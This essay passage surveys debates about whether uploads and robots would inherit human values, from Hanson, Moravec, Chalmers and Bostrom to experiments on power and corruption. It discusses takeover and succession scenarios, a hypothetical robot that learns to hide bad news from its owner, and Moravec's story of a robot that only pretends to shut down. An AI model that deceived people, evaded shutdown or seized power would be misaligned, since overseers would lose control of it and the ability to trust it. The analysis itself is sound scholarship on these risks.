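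Years later, in an interview carried by Gizmodo, he said that with good enough scans and cell models "the whole model must have the same input-output behavior" as the original. That is hard to deny, but only because "good enough" rules out every way the copying could fail. In 1994 he had asked only for the same general behaviour, without every detail, and a motive could be one of the missing details. An uploaded nurse might joke and lose her temper exactly as she used to, yet give up on a dying patient slightly sooner, and her employer could take years to notice. Biologists may also find that motives depend on parts of the body that the scan leaves out.

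The conclusion is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether the upload is conscious and whether it is the original person or somebody new. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has exactly his qualities, but Chalmers would survive if somebody killed the twin. The argument from copying depends only on the upload having the same qualities as the original.

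Even so, the difference between being someone and being exactly like her affects motives. In one of Hanson's examples, a contract lawyer, herself an upload, considers letting someone else pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, he supposes that the original would keep her spouse, her job and a painting, while the copy would start from scratch. If the copying works, the copy wakes up in love with that spouse and fond of that painting. The more accurate the copy, the more certain it is that both will want the same things, which only one of them can have.

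### What the makers cannot redesign

The makers of early uploads would have trouble changing an upload's motives, much as a programmer has trouble changing a program he cannot follow. A firm that wanted its uploaded accountant to stop caring about her children and think only of the accounts would have to find the connections responsible and learn what else they do. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, compared the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that any change may break something elsewhere. It would be easiest for the firm to leave the accountant as she is. A designed mind lacks this protection if its designer writes its goals directly, because anyone able to do that could also replace them.

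Hanson made a related point about people who never upload. He thought that if scientists understood little about the brain, even people using extensive computer aids would remain "basically the same sort of people with the same sort of motivations". This supports the case for amplification rather than the case for uploads. He expected competition among uploaded copies to favour unusual people, so he imagined voters alarmed by "machine-people" with strange values.

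Some kinds of interference are possible even without understanding how the brain works. An employer can choose whom to copy. Hanson also foresaw crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, which an experimenter could try repeatedly from an identical starting point. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thought that if it worked, someone would probably do it. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described a possible search in which experimenters alter a great many copies, find that most are impaired or mentally ill, keep the few that perform better, and delete the rest.

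Copying would make it practical to find rare alterations by trial and error. Suppose one random alteration in 10,000 makes the accountant more obedient without spoiling her work. No employer could try 10,000 brain operations on a human employee, but a firm with copies could make 30,000 attempts and have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). One success is enough, because the firm can copy the result without understanding why the alteration worked or what else it did to her. Ignorance of how the brain works therefore protects her motives only while failed experiments are expensive or forbidden. Once failures are cheap, the same ignorance prevents experimenters from telling what they have damaged.

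The protection ends completely when researchers understand the brain's large-scale organisation well enough to modify it substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds. Hanson said the "upload era" would then be over. He thought it might last a long time, at least as fast uploads experience time, but by the calendar it could be short. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, noted that researchers could emulate a brain by brute force and learn how it works later, once they could easily experiment on the emulation. Uploaded neuroscientists who thought a thousand times faster than ordinary people could do a century's thinking in about five weeks, so the first uploads might help researchers learn enough to change the uploads' own motives.

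### Chalmers on human-based systems

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the clearest later statement of the case for inherited values. Chalmers distinguishes human-based AI (extended humans and emulations of humans) from AI created in other ways. He thinks human-based systems are likely to have "the same basic values as their human sources", where "values" includes goals, desires and preferences. He offers little separate argument for this, and the support comes from his definition of emulation as a simulation detailed enough to replicate a brain's approximate patterns of behaviour, which is close to Hanson's premise 4.

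The word "basic" matters because an emulation's other values could differ from the original person's. Someone who wants to survive will still want to survive after uploading, and Chalmers thought this might lead emulations to value emulations more than ordinary people do. Designers could increase such differences by making several emulations of one person, or by adjusting an emulation's values afterwards. Emulations would probably also inherit human imperfections, since people desire things that on reflection they would prefer not to desire. Chalmers took comfort in the fact that we understand these imperfections well, but nobody has experience of how greed would affect a person who can make a million copies of himself.

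Chalmers thought humans had good self-interested reasons to take this route. He was less sure that it was morally best, because people might instead create an objectively better species. He also warned that the values we approve of in a system may not survive in later minds far beyond the human level.

He also doubted whether emulation leads to such minds. Beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately makes the copy more faithful to the person but no cleverer. To go further, someone has to run emulations faster or in large groups, modify them, or learn from them how to build something else. Extra speed doesn't change the motives, at least at first, but modification is what the makers' ignorance had prevented. The argument from copying is therefore most convincing for Vinge's weak superhumanity, which adds only speed.

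### Living among uploads

An upload with entirely human motives might still have reasons to rebel. Hanson expected copying to drive wages down while total wealth rose. Ordinary people who owned shares in the firms that lent uploads the money to buy their brains and bodies could stop working and still get richer, as long as the uploads repaid their loans. So he had to consider what would happen if the uploads refused to repay and seized other property by force.

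Hanson answered by comparing uploads to short people and to children, who could also take over, default on their student loans and stop paying for Social Security. Many groups could seize power if their members coordinated, but they rarely try. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, and his examples were neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under another group's government, and slaves. He therefore opposed banishing or owning uploads, and wanted them to borrow and lend through the same institutions as everyone else. He also warned against especially heavy taxes on them, though he preferred a tax to a ban.

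In a footnote, he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. But an upload has an advantage over a designed mind here, because she is integrated from the first day. She already has a mother and old friends, and if the copying worked, she still cares about them.

The comparison with children is weakest on money. Graduates usually hope to repay their loans out of higher salaries, and they expect a pension of their own later. An upload on a falling wage would be paying people who are richer than she is and no longer work. Hanson noted that a tax on uploads would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy is counted separately. If uploads keep a human sense of fairness, they may resent these payments more than a designed mind would.

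The number of copies causes another difficulty. If a million copies of one man each wanted an hour with his oldest friend, the visits would take 114 years in total, so most of the copies would have to look for company among other uploads. In his debate with Hanson, Hughes called the scenario a version of runaway AI "with individual viral egos". He favoured controls on upload reproduction, which might also keep uploads few enough for Hanson's comparison to hold. Hanson thought rules keeping upload wages high would be very hard to enforce, because finding hidden copies might mean inspecting every computer that could run one efficiently.

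Differences in speed would separate people even from uploads they loved. Hanson calculated that a human-shaped upload about 7 millimetres tall could move and think some 260 times faster than an ordinary person. For that upload, an hour's dinner with a human friend would seem to last almost eleven days, and a two-second pause nearly nine minutes. Hanson thought early uploads would have little reason to run so fast, because most of their co-workers would be ordinary people. As uploads became a larger part of the economy, however, communities of them would find it economical to adopt higher speeds. Uploads could then end up living apart, as Hanson feared, even if no one banished them. Integration is most plausible in the early years, while uploads are few, slow and surrounded by human colleagues.

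Copies might also coordinate much better than different people can. Shulman argued that copies of one saved upload would start with the same loyalties, and that a government could staff its army and police with them, replacing each copy before its views could drift. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people who share values perfectly can still coordinate badly. He added that uploads would need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement by copies of somebody else. That need is a better reason to expect uploads to obey the law than their friendships with humans, since it would hold even if they cared nothing for ordinary people.

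But the law that uploads need among themselves might not cover anyone else. In a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared living beside vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. He thought humans would be safe if the robots used the same law with them as among themselves. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, Hanson (2012) treated such conflicts as the familiar kind between generations. Chalmers objected that the difference in power would be far greater than between old and young. Humans might have too little to offer, and the stronger side might have little incentive to respect their laws. He thought even similar motives might not be enough, citing what happened between indigenous and invading societies, where both sides were human.

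## Robots as children who inherit human culture

The argument from copying applies only to minds copied from human brains. Moravec, who had described the copying operation, also expected robots with minds that were not copied from anyone. Engineers would build these robots, people would teach them, and the robots would inherit human culture and carry it further. The title of his book, *Mind Children*, refers to them.

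### From the 1970s essays to *Mind Children*

Moravec worked out the idea at Stanford about ten years before his book, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He argued mainly from cost. Robots no cleverer than people would be cheaper to make and maintain, would work tirelessly, could live in open space without air or artificial gravity, and could design better robots. He expected people and machines to settle space together, and thought the communities with the most machines per person would expand fastest. In the long run, the ratio of people to machines would approach zero, and "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes," would inherit the universe.

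Machines could outclass people without any ill will. Suppose a settlement starts with 1,000 people and 1,000 machines, and the people double in number every 50 years while the machines double every five. After a century there are 4,000 people and just over a billion machines, or about 262,000 machines per person, though nobody has harmed anybody. Moravec never relied on kindly motives to keep humans in charge. He accepted that people would be outclassed "regardless of how benevolent these machines are made". In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he added that even benevolent machines threaten people's existence, because they can live in the same ecological niche.

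As a consolation, he wrote that the machines would take along everything people consider important, including the information in human minds and genes, and could rebuild a whole human community "if an appropriate circumstance ever arose". In one essay he wrote that the machines "probably should" do this for their own benefit, and in the other that they certainly would. He didn't explain in either essay why they would ever find the circumstance appropriate. Keeping records of people shows only modest concern for them and does not by itself keep them alive.

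Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled how he redid his estimates of computer power and expanded the early essay into *Mind Children*. The book described two kinds of inheritance. People pass on their genes and a growing stock of culture, which they keep in their nervous systems, libraries and computers. So far, culture has needed human bodies to carry it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, Moravec argued, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He called this a new "genetic takeover", a phrase from Cairns-Smith, the chemist with the theory of crystal-based life. Leithauser (1989), in his New Yorker review *No Loyalty to DNA*, took Moravec to be asking for a new tree of life, redrawn from the roots.

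Moravec wrote in the same book that the human race would be "swept away by the tide of cultural change". Robots could therefore inherit human culture and still displace their human parents. Rome took over a great deal of Greek literature and philosophy, and many of the Greeks who taught it to Roman children were slaves. The Romans inherited the culture without acquiring much concern for the people who made it, even though they shared human instincts with their teachers. Robots would not share those instincts, so they would need something besides culture to make them care about people.

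### Where a robot's likes and dislikes come from

In a 1989 article, Moravec described robot software that receives success and trouble messages. Full batteries produce a success message, and an imminent collision produces a trouble message. The software records the time, place and activity that preceded each message, and when similar conditions recur, it issues a weaker message of the same kind in advance. Because the software records these warnings too, the robot learns to avoid the collision, then the steps that led to it, then the steps that led to those.

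Each warning has to be weaker than the one it anticipates. If each is half as strong, a warning ten steps before a collision has about a thousandth of the strength of the collision message, and the robot hardly responds to it. If each is 10 per cent stronger, the same warning is 2.6 times as strong as the collision message, and the robot may stay in its cupboard. Moravec foresaw this and called it a phobia. Success messages that grow in the same way would give the robot an addiction.

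In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) proposed separate programs called *conditioning modules*, which "define the robots likes and dislikes" and gradually shape a robot's personality. He expected them in the second generation of general-purpose robots, from about 2010, and thought first-generation robots would mostly have the personality of a washing machine. With a module that responds to "good!" and "bad!", an owner could slowly train a robot for new tasks, as people train circus animals.

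One such module would make a robot capable of boredom. In a passage reproduced on biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children* page, Moravec imagined a robot that finds a door closed and keeps knocking forever. He proposed a weak pain signal at each repetition, so that the robot would eventually give up. A reader named Amol Mali rightly objected that a robot sent to wake someone should keep knocking. Somebody therefore has to decide how easily each robot should get bored. The robot can't learn this from human culture, because people disagree about it and the right answer depends on the job.

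Kindness would also come from a module. Moravec expected later robots to run a simulation of their surroundings that included a rough model of what other people feel. A module that sent trouble messages whenever it found distress in this model "would condition the robot to act in a kindly manner". This is his clearest account of why a robot would care about anyone. The robot would learn from people what upsets them, but it would care only because an engineer had installed the module.

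The module might also teach the robot to spare people distress by hiding things from them. Suppose an old woman's sister dies, and the letter with the news arrives while the robot is sorting the post. The robot's model predicts that reading it will distress her, so the module sends a trouble message and the robot learns to hide letters, whereas a friend would give her the letter and stay with her.

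An engineer could add a module for honesty, but it and the existing module would affect each other. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, thought the modules would interact with one another, with the robot's other programs and with its surroundings in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". Since a badly chosen set might endanger the people testing it, he wanted factories to screen the candidates in simulation first. Screening is sensible, but it catches only the faults that testers notice, and a robot that keeps all bad news from a household may look to them like a great success.

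### Laws, taxes and customers

Moravec proposed to govern whole companies in the same way. By about 2050, he expected automated corporations to do nearly all the productive work while people lived on government pensions funded by corporate taxes. A corporation's reasoning might be immensely powerful, but much simpler conditioning modules would set its goals. People would build these modules around an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human rights and anti-trust provisions. Such corporations would have "no desire to cheat" and would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". They might still interpret the laws creatively, so people would have to spend some time adjusting them. Built-in "police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any that went wrong.

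Robots would not have the vote, and Moravec saw little reason for qualms about keeping them in bondage. He argued that enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination because the slave's inherited needs and motives work against it, whereas "a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role". This makes it hard to count Moravec among the believers in inherited motives. At this stage of his scheme, people are safe because the robots have *not* inherited the human desire for freedom, which would lead them to want the vote.

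Customers would be a second influence. Companies would need income to pay their taxes, most of that income would come from human buyers, and only companies that pleased those buyers would survive. So human tastes would keep shaping robots long after people stopped building them.

Human customers have influence over the companies only as long as somebody enforces the tax. Suppose ten companies each pay $10 million in tax, the government hands the $100 million to the public, and the public spends it all on the companies' products. Each company has good reason to please people, since otherwise the money goes to a rival. But as a group, the companies have given away $100 million worth of goods and received their own money back, so they would all be better off if they all stopped paying. The built-in laws are what make the companies pay and stop them colluding, so customers can't be an independent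 safeguard in case those laws fail.

Platt pressed Moravec on this point in 1995, suggesting that companies would look for loopholes and that the police clauses were only a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that everything would depend on how people created it. The arrangement might end, he said, when a company moves its research into space, where there are fewer regulations, and then goes bankrupt on Earth. Its research division would carry on without customers, taxes or supervision as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In his 1994 essay, Moravec expected the old laws to matter less and less to such orphaned divisions as they redesigned themselves.

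### What Moravec told *Wired* and what Platt added

The strongest statement of inherited values in the *Wired* profile is in Platt's words rather than Moravec's. Platt wrote that the machines of the far future will develop from their initial programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA, and that they "should retain many of our priorities and values" even when they are smarter than people. He may have been summarising what Moravec told him, or adding a step that seemed to be missing.

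Moravec's remark that the robots' goals and methods would be imitations of ours was about an early period in which they would "still be in our thrall", with people still designing and programming them. Robots at that stage would unsurprisingly pursue human goals. He is not quoted in the interview as extending the claim to robots that have begun to redesign themselves.

Platt also goes further than Moravec on love. He describes a supremely powerful intelligence that will love humanity enough to re-create it. Moravec used the word "love" for his household robot, which would have its owner's interests at heart "because that's how it's programmed". He said only that the machines that would eventually take over the Earth "will be interested in us", as people today are interested in the origins of life. Interest is a much weaker motive than love, since biologists who study the origins of life do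 not feel any obligation to microbes.

Moravec did not think humanity would last long once the machines in space turned their attention to Earth, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". Afterwards the machines might reconstruct human civilisation in a simulation, using data compression to leave out whatever was unimportant. He would not call this a demise. He described the robots as "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. The comparison is flawed because children do not normally cause their parents' deaths by needing the space.

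### Minsky's mind-children

Marvin Minsky liked Moravec's name for the robots. In his Scientific American article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered, "Yes, but they will be our children". He saw little sense in separating "us" from "them", mainly because he expected people to become the machines by attaching new devices to their brains, replacing worn-out parts, and eventually replacing everything.

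If it happened like that, no outsiders would ever take over. Minsky could also appeal to an argument about copying brains much like Hanson's.

Minsky also wrote about entirely new minds, which people would compose "in accord with considered desires and designs" and which need not start out as ignorant as babies. He asked, without answering, what these mind-children should know, how many there should be, and "who should decide their attributes." He complained that no popular system of ethics was ready to answer. These are good questions, but they make sense only if designers can choose the attributes. Calling both kinds of mind our children suggests that both would resemble us, but we have reason to expect that only of the minds that began as human brains.

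### Weizenbaum, Penrose and Joy

Platt reports that Weizenbaum compared *Mind Children* with *Mein Kampf* but does not give his reasoning. Weizenbaum had made a more useful objection in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He argued that the problems an organism has to face make it what it is, and that human problems arise from biological and emotional needs. Even a computer that learned from people would therefore have an intelligence alien to human concerns. Judging by his essays, Moravec would most likely reply that robots would have needs too, since trouble messages do for a robot what pain does for an animal. That reply accepts that needs matter, but the needs it describes are a robot's own, such as avoiding flat batteries and collisions. Having them gives a robot no more reason to care whether a child is hungry.

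Roger Penrose reviewed Moravec's book for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He complained that Moravec did not separate established science from wild speculation and ignored the possibility that computation alone does not produce consciousness. Penrose warned that if it does not, and robots take over anyway, "insentient robots" will rule the planet. Whether robots are conscious matters enormously if they are to replace people altogether, because otherwise nobody will be there to enjoy the inheritance. For people who have to live beside a robot, its behaviour may matter more than its feelings. Moravec's answer, as Platt reported it five years later, was to ask how anyone could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it seems conscious and says that it is. That makes the worry hard to settle but does not remove it.

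Penrose believed that no computer of the present kind could achieve genuine understanding, so people would go on supplying the motivation. He defended this view again in *Shadows of the Mind*, which includes an imaginary dialogue where a man confounds a robot with a theorem of logic and shuts it down with a secret control. *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, Moravec's (1995) reply, continues the dialogue. The robot has only pretended to shut down. The man turns out to be Penrose, and the robots have been rejuvenating him out of "fondness" and a "great debt", because his failure to prove humans superior persuaded the world to accept intelligent machines. Moravec's continuation is a joke, but it fits the future he hoped for fairly well, since the robot is affectionate and grateful, the off switch doesn't work, and Penrose gets to live on.

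Penrose also objected to Moravec's cheerful account of computer viruses that might mutate and evolve outside human control. He replied that biological selection had had billions of years to work, and he found it "almost inconceivable" that anyone could trust a similar process among programs. Moravec's likeliest answer is in the 1994 essay, where he argued that intelligent beings can plan their own changes, and that very long-lived ones gain from a reputation for decency because others will want to deal with them. Yet he also wrote there that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter". Moreover, a good reputation is useful for attracting partners, but people who had been thoroughly outclassed might no longer be worth having as partners.

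Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, attacked the family comparison in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that *Wired* published in 2000. He thought a robot's existence would be so unlike a human one that robots would not be our children in any sense, and he urged people to give up research on the most dangerous technologies. Moravec would probably have answered the second point with an argument he had made in 1978. If the United States stopped developing technology, he wrote, it would lose to the Soviet military or to its trading partners, and if the whole human race stopped, a virus or an asteroid would eventually destroy it. Even if he was right, this shows only that the machines are coming, not that they would be our children.

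Machine succession still has defenders, and they rely less on inherited values than Platt's version of Moravec did. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession is inevitable. He argued that nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, that researchers will find out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. This argument does not depend on what the machines want. Sutton thought people could choose whether to regard them as offspring and be proud of them. Daniel Faggella, who writes about a "worthy successor", asks mainly that it be conscious and keep creating new forms of value, and does not require those values to be human.

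## Inherited drives as a danger in powerful minds

Moravec's scheme kept people safe from robots partly by not giving the robots the human desire for freedom. Other human motives might be even worse to put into a very powerful mind. Several writers worried about uploads and amplified people because they accepted that both would inherit human motives.

### Fang and talon

Vinge based his warning about a sinister elite on the "evolutionary baggage" that makes humans treat competition as deadly. He thought much of this deadliness might be unnecessary today, because losers can copy the winners' tricks and winners absorb losers into their enterprises. But amplifying people's intelligence would not remove the baggage.

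If two amplified engineers ran rival firms and one firm was about to fail, its owner could sell it, join the winner and live very comfortably. But if he felt the defeat as a threat to his life, he might try to sabotage the winner instead. The winner would have the same instincts and know it, so she would have a reason to strike first. Amplification would have made both of them better at sabotage without reducing their fear.

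Vinge concluded that a mind built from scratch "might possibly" be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". Yudkowsky also distrusted human minds with great power. Vinge was right to hedge, since a mind that has no fear of losing may also have no affection for anyone. Evolved aggression can also shape a designed mind through the people who pay for it. A general who fears a rival is unlikely to order a gentle machine, and Vinge had argued in the same essay that competition between people would favour the more dangerous ones.

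### Moravec's rules for people who become robots

In his 1994 essay, Moravec compared robots that enjoy service to the worker castes of social insects and to self-sacrificing mothers. Nobody could count on a person to be so content to serve. He expected engineers to build the law into every automated company, but he also expected that people could replace every part of their bodies and brains with something better. A human who did this would have no built-in law and could grow into "something seriously dangerous".

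Moravec worried much less about people who stayed human. He expected prosperity to remove most of the instinctive triggers of aggression, and robots to deal with the remaining troublemakers. Robots would serve as guards, detectives and bodyguards, and if all else failed, as doctors who could rebuild a victim from fragments or a digital recording. The laws built into companies would also limit the powers they could sell to people. A violent man would therefore be mostly a nuisance, unless he could extend his own mind and body until the guards could no longer stop him.

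Moravec expected that if voters banned conversion, some people would convert in secret, leading to "very ugly confrontations" when the authorities found them. If voters allowed it freely, converted humans might "routinely trample the planet", on purpose or by accident. His proposed compromise would let people on Earth improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted more would have to leave Earth and give up legal standing as a human being, including police protection, a subsidised income and the vote. In return, they would get enough money to set up a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom once there. Voters might let one copy of the person stay behind, psychologically altered to prefer staying, while an "emboldened edition" emigrated.

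Exile means Earth gives up all control over the people it considers too dangerous to live with. Moravec expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", so the exiles would pull ahead. He suggested that the companies' police clauses might grow into a planetary defence, but Earth's slower economy would have to provide it. People willing to give up home, income and vote for unlimited growth are probably also more ambitious than their neighbours, and their emboldened copies would be bolder still. Exile would give those who stay time and distance, but the greatest power would go to people with unusually strong versions of the drives that made conversion dangerous.

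### One upload far ahead of everyone

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, stated the worry more precisely. He defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In one class of these disasters, which he called *shrieks*, some kind of posthuman world arrives but realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. The first shriek on his list is "take-over by a transcending upload".

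In this scenario, uploads arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. An upload is easy to improve, since its operators can run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its design. At some point the upload becomes clever enough to improve itself, and each version designs a better successor. If this happens suddenly, one upload may reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stays near the human level. It could then invent technologies nobody else has and, if it wished, stop anyone else from uploading. The future would reflect the preferences of "one particular egoistical upload".

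Bostrom assumed that the copying works, and he wrote that a successful procedure preserves the original person's values. In this scenario, those values cause the disaster. Even an ordinary man has reason to keep such power to himself if he is vain, likes to be first, and suspects that others would misuse it.

Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among both the shrieks and the *bangs*, sudden disasters in which intelligent life dies out. In his example of a bang, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The egoistical upload might be less deadly, because vain people want others around to admire them. But people can also want others around to dominate, and Bostrom thought the worst worlds run by uploads would be "worse than worthless".

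Human egoism could still shape the future if uploads were avoided. Bostrom also described a scenario in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, so that the future reflects the peculiar values of its owners or designers. He assigned substantial probability to "shrieks", his term for outcomes in which posthumanity is reached but realizes only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. But he left open whether it might still be important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than artificial intelligence.

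### Motives without checks

Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom all relied on something like the following argument, though none of them set it out in steps.

1. Ordinary human motives sometimes make it attractive to harm other people.
2. Among people of roughly equal power, the others can resist, punish or refuse to cooperate, and this prevents much of the harm.
3. Nobody could do these things to a person who had become far more capable than everyone else.
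4. Motives that are tolerable among near equals therefore need not be tolerable in that person.

A person's motives do not have to change for greater power to make him dangerous. Suppose he would gain *g* from a harmful act, guilt and sympathy would weigh against it by *c*, others would punish him with probability *p*, and he would lose *L* if they did. He refrains as long as *c + pL* is at least *g*.

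Suppose a man covets his neighbour's garden. Having it would be worth 10 to him, but stealing it would cause him guilt equal to a loss of 4, and there is a 50 per cent chance that a court would fine him 20. His expected loss from stealing is 4 + (0.5 × 20) = 14, which is more than the garden is worth to him, so he leaves it alone. If he becomes an upload that no court can punish, the expected loss falls to 4 and he takes the garden, even though he is no greedier than before.

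A second man values the garden equally, but the guilt he would feel at taking it counts for 12. He leaves it alone with or without a court. While the court is working, the two men behave identically, and their neighbours may think equally well of both. A lifetime of good behaviour among people who can punish bad behaviour is therefore rather poor evidence of what someone would do if nobody could stop him.

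The third step depends on how far ahead of others the person is. If a thousand people become superhuman together, they are near equals again and can restrain one another, so Bostrom's scenario requires the upload to get ahead suddenly. But they might not bother to restrain one another to protect people who had stayed ordinary.

### What experiments on power have found

The algebra treats conscience as fixed. The danger would be greater if power also weakened it, for example by making people less attentive to how things look to others. Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) reported evidence for this in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. In one experiment, 42 undergraduates wrote about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. They then read about a bad dinner at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague e-mails the friend that it was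 "marvelous, just marvelous". The participants know this is sarcasm, but the friend has no way of knowing.

The students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was. Those who had written about having power gave an average rating of 3.74, as though the friend knew what they knew about the dinner, compared with 4.84 among those who had written about being powerless. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of study.

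The effect did not hold up when Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people in *Many Labs 3*. The averages were 3.80 and 3.75, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10), so any real effect is probably tiny.

Galinsky's group had also asked people to draw an E on their foreheads, and those who had been thinking about power more often drew it to be readable from their own side. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated this in person and online. They found an overall odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33, which is too wide to settle whether the effect is real. Lammers and colleagues, including Galinsky, argued that the effect of recalling power depends on how easily the memory comes to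 mind. They may be right, but an effect that sensitive is a weak basis for predicting anything about people who actually hold power.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave 162 students at a Swiss business school real power over real money. As "leaders", the students decided how much they and their followers would be paid. A leader could take an extra 50 points at a total cost of 60 to the followers. Some leaders had one follower and others three, and some had an additional option that gave them 150 points and cost the followers 180. The estimated chance that a leader would choose to profit at the followers' expense was 39 per cent with one follower and no additional option, and 78 per cent with three followers and the additional option.

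In a second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent endorsed taking the extra money. They then gave some leaders more followers and, later, the more lucrative option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking the money, 47 per cent of those with less power never took it in the last two stages of the game, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power.

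These results are more convincing than the restaurant study, but they do not show that power weakens conscience. The additional option tripled the leader's possible profit, so it raised *g*. Adding followers spread the same total loss over three people, so each victim lost less. No follower in either group could punish a leader. Even among the weaker leaders, more than half broke a rule they had just endorsed, but without a group of leaders whom followers could punish, it is impossible to tell how much the lack of punishment contributed.

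These students were very different from a superhuman mind. The leaders in the second experiment earned about $59 on average, were no smarter than their followers, and went back to being ordinary students afterwards. An upload that could make almost anything might have little reason to take other people's money. It might still want revenge or admiration, and payment games don't measure what someone with power over the whole world would do to get either.

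### Conscience and the choice of candidates

People also inherit conscience and affection, which can restrain them even when nobody can enforce good behaviour. A baby cannot resist or punish its parents, yet most parents treat their babies with great kindness. In the terms used above, the parents' *c* is so high that *p* hardly matters. Strangers cannot rely on such love, but the example shows that a human mind can have almost complete power over someone without abusing it.

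Moravec expected people who had converted and left Earth to remain "humanly decent", and asked why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. But the man who took the garden did so because his conscience had always been slightly too weak for the temptation, not because he had chosen to become a psychopath.

Power may affect people differently, so it matters who is uploaded first. For *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. When people with a weak moral identity felt powerful, they acted more selfishly, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. The researchers proposed that feeling powerful makes people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and people with a weak one less alert. If the same held for uploads, power would make someone with a strong moral identity safer.

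Bendahan and colleagues, however, found that leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of additional power. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so both findings could be correct. But in another paid experiment, *Does power corrupt the mind?*, leaders with more followers relied less on principle when they reasoned about moral issues. Testing candidates beforehand might therefore measure a conscience that they lose once they are in charge.

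Even a good test leaves a project with an awkward choice between uploading one person and uploading many. Suppose one candidate in 100 would abuse great power, and the test catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of the others. About one in 900 of those who pass will be dangerous. Uploading just one of them will probably be fine, but if that person is dangerous, nobody can correct the mistake. With a thousand uploads, the chance of including at least one dangerous person rises to about 67 per cent, but there are also hundreds of decent people who might stop him.

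The candidates are also unlikely to be a random sample. Bendahan and colleagues pointed out that people who are already corrupt "at heart" may seek power, which would make corruption more common among volunteers than in the general population. A cautious project might prefer people who have to be persuaded to take part, but ambitious candidates could pretend to be reluctant.

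## The Extropian ideal of remaking oneself

A project that could not find a safe person to upload might try to make someone safe. The Extropians would have liked the idea, provided people changed themselves. They saw evolved motives as raw material, some excellent and some faulty, and thought anyone with the right tools should be free to decide which was which. On this view, inherited aggression is not very worrying because people can remove it, though they could probably remove affection too.

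### Self-transformation in the Extropian Principles

Max More described Extropians' shared attitudes in a manifesto, the Extropian Principles, which he revised for more than a decade. Version 2.01, dated August 1992 and reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, already includes "self-transformation" as a principle, meaning "continual moral, intellectual, and physical self-improvement" along with biological and neurological augmentation. He did not mention emotions. He did list "personal power" among the things to seek, but replaced it with "effectiveness" in later versions.

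More (1996) posted version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles*, dated January 1996, to the mailing list that July. He wrote that people who want to live freely among others must "maintain control of the impulses built into the human organism". He also described posthumans as "self-programming", which goes much further than controlling impulses. A man who reprograms himself to remove his temper no longer has to control it every day, but a mistake in the programming could be permanent.

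A month later, More considered putting self-transformation under "limitless improvement", but he kept it as a separate principle and expanded it. His draft of September 1998, *Extropian Principles 3.0*, had seven principles instead of five, and in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), self-transformation included "emotional and psychological refinement". More wrote that evolution has left people with "animalistic urges" that prompt them to hostility, fear and domination, and that Extropians try to rise above these. He described the self as a bundle of desires and drives, produced by evolution and culture, from which each person has to choose. Not everyone welcomed the new version; in a list thread called *v2.5 vs v3.0*, one contributor quoted the old principles and praised them for having "enough GRIT".

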